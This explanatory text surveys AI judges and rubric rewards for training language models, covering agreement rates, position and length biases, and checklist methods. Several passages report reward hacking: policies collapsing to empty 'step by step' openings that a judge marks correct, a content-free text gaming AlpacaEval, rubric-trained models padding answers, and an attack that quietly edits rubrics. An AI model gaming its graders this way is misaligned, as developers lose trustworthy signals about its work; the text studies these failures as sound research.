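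In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used AI labels to train Anthropic's models to be harmless. A model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised and rewrote each answer according to a principle from a short written list, the "constitution". The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. The tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model chose the one that better followed a principle from the list. This produced about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers still used human comparisons for helpfulness, about 135,000 of them, and trained one reward model on both sets.

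When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a target of 60% corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, so the reward model was trained toward only a small gap even when the judge was most confident.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm, and about as helpful. But the comparison changed more than the source of the labels. Anthropic's earlier annotators had often rewarded evasive refusals, while the crowdworkers in the new test were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one. Some of the gain may have come from stating the standard more clearly.

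Lee and colleagues at Google ran a more direct test. They trained one policy on human comparisons and another on comparisons by a larger language model, then asked people to judge the results.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

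On a separate test of harmlessness, people rated 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, compared with 76% after human feedback and 64% before either. The benefit did not depend entirely on having a stronger model as the judge. When the judge was the same size as the policy, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, and 74% when the judge scored summaries directly.

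These results show that AI labels can replace human ones without an obvious loss in human approval. They leave open whether either policy became more accurate, because evaluators who miss an error in one policy's answers will probably miss it in the other's.

### How to read an agreement figure

Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. That rate depends heavily on what counts as agreement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 85% of pairs and humans agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

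Ties also explain a result in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Two researchers and two LLM judges compared AI-written research proposals on ten topics, using five criteria, including novelty and clarity.

| Who is compared | Same verdict | One tie, one winner | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 44.0% | 46.0% | 10.0% |
| Researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.7% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
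| Researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0% | 27.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.0% | 11.3% | 6.7% |

In the first column, the LLM judges look much more reliable than people, perhaps partly because one researcher declared a tie in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. The other researcher and the LLM judges never did so in more than 17%. Outright contradictions were rare in every row. With only two researchers and ten topics, the true rate of agreement between people could also plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 58%.

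Jin and colleagues provide a better test, in which three human annotators and six language models judged 300 pairs. The annotators agreed with each other on 77–80% of pairs and with the models on 74–90%. The models agreed with one another on 90–96%.

Agreement between the models is higher than independent errors would predict. If two judges are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and err independently, they agree with probability

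$$ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

The average agreement of 78% between annotators implies that each is right about 88% of the time. Their average agreement of 83% with the models then implies that each model is right about 94% of the time. Two such models should agree on 88% of pairs, but they agreed on 93%. Ties make the calculation rough, but the extra agreement suggests that the models share something the annotators do not. This could be a bias or an ability to spot errors that people miss, and agreement rates alone cannot show which.

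### Consistency and accuracy

An AI judge can also give an answer almost the same score every time and still judge badly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each on a 100-point scale. One gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and the other for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine people, whose scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average. The more consistent judge overrated answers by an average of 23 points.

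Those judges had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a very weak model from 2019 wrote the answers, so the low correlations are weak evidence about current judges. The distinction still applies to any judge. A language model run with little randomness will repeat its verdicts whether they are right or wrong. Averaging several runs reduces random variation but not a fixed bias, and a panel of different models reduces bias only where the models' biases differ.

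Checking the judge against human labels is unreliable when the labels themselves contain errors. Suppose annotators pick the better answer in 80 of 100 pairs and a longer but worse answer in the other 20. A judge that always picks the better answer will match 80% of their labels, while one that shares their bias toward length will match all of them. A developer who selects judges by agreement will then keep the worse one. Developers run the same risk when they revise a judge's instructions to make it agree more often with human labels. To find such errors, they need pairs for which they know the better answer independently of the labels, such as pairs in which one answer has a planted error.

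Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that when a person and a model disagree, critics should not assume the person is right. They repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and three human coders. Apart from an older, weaker model, the models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. The models disagreed mostly on texts that divided the coders, and clearer instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, not from faulty models.

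This is good evidence that a capable model can apply a written definition about as well as a careful person. However, the three coders were the researchers themselves, and the tasks had explicit rules for assigning a text to one of two categories. Choosing the more helpful of two answers usually requires weighing several qualities without a rule for how much each one counts. The study also does not show that the shared verdicts are correct, because the researchers chose a method that does not require knowing the truth.

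### Measured biases

The order in which an AI judge sees two answers can change its verdict. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of pairs, and an early version of Claude for only 24%. Later judges are more consistent but still affected. In Ma and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict when the order was swapped at least 89% of the time on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 80%. On significance and clarity, Opus kept only 72–76% of its verdicts.

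Developers can run the judge on each pair of answers in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of judge calls. Averaging cancels a bias toward the answer shown first, but it does not improve the judge's ability to identify the better answer.

Judges may also favour their own style. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human voters did, and the early Claude model gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure that this was self-preference. The risk matters for datasets like the one from Jin and colleagues, where every set of answers GPT-4 labelled included one of its own.

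Familiar content may have a similar effect. When Ma and colleagues removed the literature search from their proposal-writing system, its proposals cited fewer and older works. Claude Opus 4.8 still rated them almost as highly as the originals, with a score of 49.5% against them on 30 topics. Ma and colleagues suggest this was partly because the judge favoured familiar ideas. Alternatively, the search may have added little.

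Answer length can change how capable a model appears. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked a GPT-4 model to write more or less concisely. Its win rate against its own standard answers, as scored by an LLM judge, ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Such a correction works for a known bias, but it also removes any real benefit of a fuller answer.

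Judges sometimes reward answers with no useful content. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Xiaosen Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) wrote a single text that answered no question and submitted it for every prompt on AlpacaEval 2. The text exploited the format of the judge's instructions and achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%.

A policy can find such weaknesses without anyone designing an attack. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run in which an LLM judge compared the policy's answers with reference answers. The policy's output collapsed to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening phrase about solving the problem step by step. The judge marked these openings as correct. The researchers made a judge more resistant by training it on similar empty openings marked as wrong. This helps against the tricks they had found,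 but not necessarily against new ones.

### Picking winners where people are divided

A judge that always names a winner hides disagreement, just as a majority label does. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues tested LLM judges on pairs that had divided annotators, and the judges usually still picked a winner. A policy rewarded for winning will learn one side of a real difference in taste as if everyone agreed on it.

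The choice of judge can determine which system wins. Ma and colleagues compared their system with a rival on 100 topics. On clarity, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured their system with a score of 77%, while Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the rival, giving their system 34%. A developer who used only one of these judges would get a clear result and not see the disagreement.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend running several AI judges and sending the pairs they disagree on to people. This should find some contested pairs, but models with similar preferences will agree on pairs that divide the public, and nobody will review those.

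### TASTE

AI judges are most useful where neither a program nor an ordinary annotator can tell which answer is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on one such task, choosing between proposals for AI safety research.

A language model wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed with one another's preferences 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgments in which the proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

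Another researcher would match these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, and the others scored as low as about 41%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so nearly all the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The human estimate is also imperfect, because it often combines one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's for the second. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

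Some of the models' failures came from judging proposals by how well they answered the question that had prompted them. The models often did this when both proposals answered the same question, even though they had the same instructions as the researchers not to focus on it. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger shifts tended to score worse, even after averaging over both orders.

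Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More effort might help, since Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. A deeper limit is that nobody carried out the proposed research, so TASTE measures whether models agree with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

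Models do much better at research tasks that give them results to learn from. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research problems and a separate coding agent to run the experiments they designed. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). TASTE tested different models and skills, so the results cannot be compared directly, but the contrast suggests that strong research ability does not guarantee good judgment about proposals when there are no results to correct it.

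### The objections that move elsewhere

AI judges improve on human annotators most clearly in cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones, though Jin and colleagues still found GPT-4 too expensive to label all their pairs. Using an AI judge also addresses the objections about fatigue and random error well, because it doesn't tire and developers can reduce its random variation by running it several times.

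Using a single AI judge concentrates systematic error. If one of 40 contractors misinterprets an instruction, roughly a fortieth of the data is affected, whereas the same mistake by the judge can affect every pair. Developers can correct the judge's error more easily once they find it, because they can change the instructions and relabel everything overnight. But the error is harder to notice, because a consistent judge doesn't produce the contradictory labels that would reveal a problem among contractors.

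Using an AI judge moves the conflict between people's values from the annotators' choices to the choice of judge and its instructions. Anthropic's constitution replaced many thousands of separate human judgments about harm with a short list of principles that anyone can read and dispute. This is more open, but a small group of researchers still chose the list, and a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" doesn't define harm, so the result depends on how the judge interprets it.

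Overoptimisation remains in all three methods. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues trained the policy against a reward model fitted to the judge's choices. They found that policies trained too long became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most replies, such as telling users they were valued and cared for. Direct scoring trains the policy against the judge itself, so the policy can learn to exploit the judge's faults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects a similar problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, complaining that it is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wants something else. This is one commentator's impression and does not establish how OpenAI trained the model.

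AI judges could help most with evidence that is available but too long for people to read. An annotator with five minutes cannot study a 10,000-line log, but a language model can search it for a failed installation missing from the final report, as long as the agent has not suppressed the log.

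## Do written rubrics give a better reward than comparisons?

When an LLM judge gives only an overall verdict, nobody can see how much accuracy, clarity or length counted towards it. A rubric reward grades answers against written criteria, so people can read them before training starts. Supporters hope rubrics will bring some of the precision of verifiable rewards to fields such as medicine and law, where no single check can show whether an answer is good.

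### From criteria to a reward

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot how to treat a headache. The developers, or a language model they use, write criteria for this prompt and give each one a weight. A judge then marks each criterion as met or not met.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose of a common painkiller | 5 | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | No |
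| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes |

The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. With $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise,

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j} = \frac{5 \times 1 + 3 \times 0 + 2 \times 1}{5 + 3 + 2} = 0.7.$$

Training on a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check is ordinary RLVR. Developers can also skip the formula, show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one score from 1 to 10.

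### Answers that meet the criteria and are still poor

This rubric mistakenly omits the warfarin. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Yet an answer that recommends ibuprofen at the usual dose, says when to see a doctor and uses plain language scores 1.0. An answer that warns against ibuprofen and gives the dose of a safer painkiller, but does not say when to see a doctor, scores 0.7. A more accurate judge would not help, because both scores are correct under the rubric.

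In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn to exploit such gaps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions using rubrics and a strong grader, then had three leading language models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

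The likely reason is that rubric writers can list facts an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something. A policy can therefore raise its reward by adding material, which brings back the bias towards length. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the judges were all language models. But such judges usually favour long answers, so judge bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the shorter originals.

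A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. In the headache example, an answer with the wrong dose can still earn 0.5 from the other two criteria, the same score as an answer that gets only the dose right.

### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using reference answers. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. Under the fixed weights in one version of the method, an answer that gave the wrong dose but met the other six criteria would still score 81%.

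The best version gave the judge the rubric and asked for a single score. It achieved relative gains over a judge without a rubric of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. None of the baselines was a reward model trained on preference comparisons, so the study doesn't test whether rubrics beat comparisons. HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, and the same language model acted as judge in training and testing, so the gain there may partly reflect the similarity between the two. The GPQA-Diamond result avoids most of this problem, but the gain is much smaller.

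A further experiment on HealthBench tested who should write the criteria.

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric on its own added about 8 points, and using both added 12. Model-written criteria did as well as human-written ones, but only when the model had a good answer to work from.

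### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared rubrics with reward models trained on preference data. For each of 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations, a 72-billion-parameter model read several answers of varying quality, wrote yes-or-no questions that covered the ways an answer could fail, and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. The same model then graded pairs of answers from a smaller policy, with help from programs where an exact check was possible. The researchers used DPO to train the policy to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average, so the method still trains on pairs but doesn't need an annotator to choose between them.

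The baselines used the same procedure with two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM, or with the same judge and no checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge, no checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
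| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved all five results. The same judge without the checklist made all five worse, some only slightly, so the written criteria mattered. But the paper's title overstates the result. The checklist did best on IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether a model follows explicit constraints, while Skywork did better on the two tests of general conversation. Both reward models date from 2024, before the carefully curated Skywork-Reward-V2, so the study did not test rubrics against the best comparison data.

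In early trials, some policies wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues had to notice this before they could fix it by adding to every checklist a criterion that required a direct response to the request.

### Comparisons return inside the rubric

A checklist gives GRPO no training signal once every answer passes it. If four stories all have "a clear plot", for example, all four earn the same reward. A judge that compares the plots in pairs can still rank them, giving win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

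Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, combined written criteria with comparisons. When they used absolute rubric scores, the training reward for short stories kept rising after the stories stopped improving. They instead had a frozen copy of the starting model compare eight stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, and rewarded each story with its share of wins. They also added a new criterion every 100 updates and gave it half the total weight, because training on any one criterion improved the stories overall for only about that long.

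The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the original model's.

| | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the comparisons. Three professional annotators also preferred the full method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, but they did not compare the full method's stories with the absolute-score version's. On HealthBench, comparisons raised the gain only from 13.4% to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues say comparisons helped less there because the criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to check.

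Human experts may also find comparisons easier. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged a language model's answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three intended levels of quality. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores, and comparisons took less than half the time. The difference was smaller for individual judgments, where 67% of comparisons and 54% of rubric scores favoured the answer intended to be better.

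*SoK: Grading Open-Text Legal Answers* (2026) objects that the quality levels changed every aspect of an answer together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover. It also objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. It cites a test on US law exams in which a pairwise judge with a rubric did as well as ordinary rubric scoring. JudgmentBench also concerns evaluation, so it doesn't show which method would train a better policy.

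Still, these results make it hard to argue that comparisons are obsolete, because comparisons can separate good answers after absolute scores have levelled off. The results do not show that developers need human comparisons, since a language model made all the comparisons used for training in the story experiment.

A rubric can also make each comparison more informative. Motwani and colleagues calculate that when an overall choice depends equally on $K$ criteria and the answers are close, it gives about $1/K^2$ as much information about one criterion as a choice on that criterion alone. With ten criteria, that is about 1%. But comparing answers on each criterion separately takes many comparisons, such as 364 per prompt for eight answers and 13 criteria.

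### Making the reward harder to exploit

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tried to make rubric grading more reliable for questions about images. If a criterion has an exact answer, such as a number or a time, a language model extracts the value from the policy's response and a program checks it. The extractor cannot copy the correct value because it does not see it. An LLM judge grades the remaining criteria.

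They also made some criteria essential, so that failing one reduces the whole reward to zero. If the dose were essential in the headache example, an answer with the wrong dose would earn 0 instead of 0.5.

The method raised a model's average over 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to 78.2, compared with 77.4 for RLVR on the same data. On two other datasets it beat RLVR by 1.3 and 1.7 points. The researchers did not test a preference reward model. The program checks modestly reduced undeserved credit for answers designed to fool the grader, from 21.2% to 18.0%.

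An essential criterion helps only if someone included it in the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore repairs defects in a rubric before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step so the policy has no fixed target to exploit. When Motwani and colleagues dropped criteria at random with absolute scores, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one writing benchmark but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

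### Who chooses the criteria and weights?

Rubrics are most useful for answering the complaint that a reward model's standard is hidden. Anyone can read a rubric and object to a criterion such as a bonus for confident openings, which nobody could find by reading a reward model's parameters. A rubric can also protect a minority that would be outvoted in comparisons. In the college advice example, developers could require the chatbot to mention the Pell Grant even if most users would rather not read about it, though they could just as easily leave that requirement out.

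People can agree on the criteria and still disagree about how much each should count. Suppose one doctor grades headache answers with a weight of 5 for the right dose, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and 2 for plain language. Another doctor thinks saying when to see a doctor matters more than the dose, and swaps those two weights. An answer with the right dose in plain language scores 0.7 under the first doctor's weights and 0.5 under the second's. An answer that says when to see a doctor, also in plain language, scores 0.5 and 0.7. Averaging the weights gives both answers 0.6, so the reward hides the doctors' disagreement just as a single preference score would.

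The weights in a rubric may matter less than the choice of criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels marking each criterion's importance, the HealthBench score rose only from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. These scores are averages, so weights could still decide the outcome in the cases people care most about.

It can matter a great deal who writes the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites a test on difficult pairs in which human-written rubrics improved LLM judges' accuracy by an average of 27% over model-written ones. The model-written rubrics tended to focus on format and length. In another test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with simple model-written rubrics. Model-written rubrics may have done better on HealthBench because of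 the reference answers.

A written rubric is visible, but it can still change without anyone noticing. The same survey describes an attack in which natural-looking edits to a rubric lowered a judge's accuracy in a chosen area by up to 27.9%, while the judge's benchmark scores stayed about the same.

### Learning rubrics from human comparisons

Developers can also use human comparisons to find the criteria. A language model reads chosen and rejected answers and suggests criteria that might explain the choices, and the developers keep those that predict choices well. Among the methods in the survey by Chen, Han and colleagues, Rubric-ARROW uses preference data to train a rubric writer and a judge in turn. AutoRubric-T2I, designed for image generation, starts with many candidate criteria and removes the less useful ones.

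A rubric learned this way can reproduce the annotators' mistakes. If they favour longer answers, a criterion such as "covers the topic in more detail" will predict their choices and be kept. People can see this criterion and remove it or add a limit on length, which is an advantage over a reward model. But they may not recognise the bias if the criterion has a respectable name such as "thoroughness", and they cannot tell from the comparisons whether annotators valued the extra information or just the extra words.
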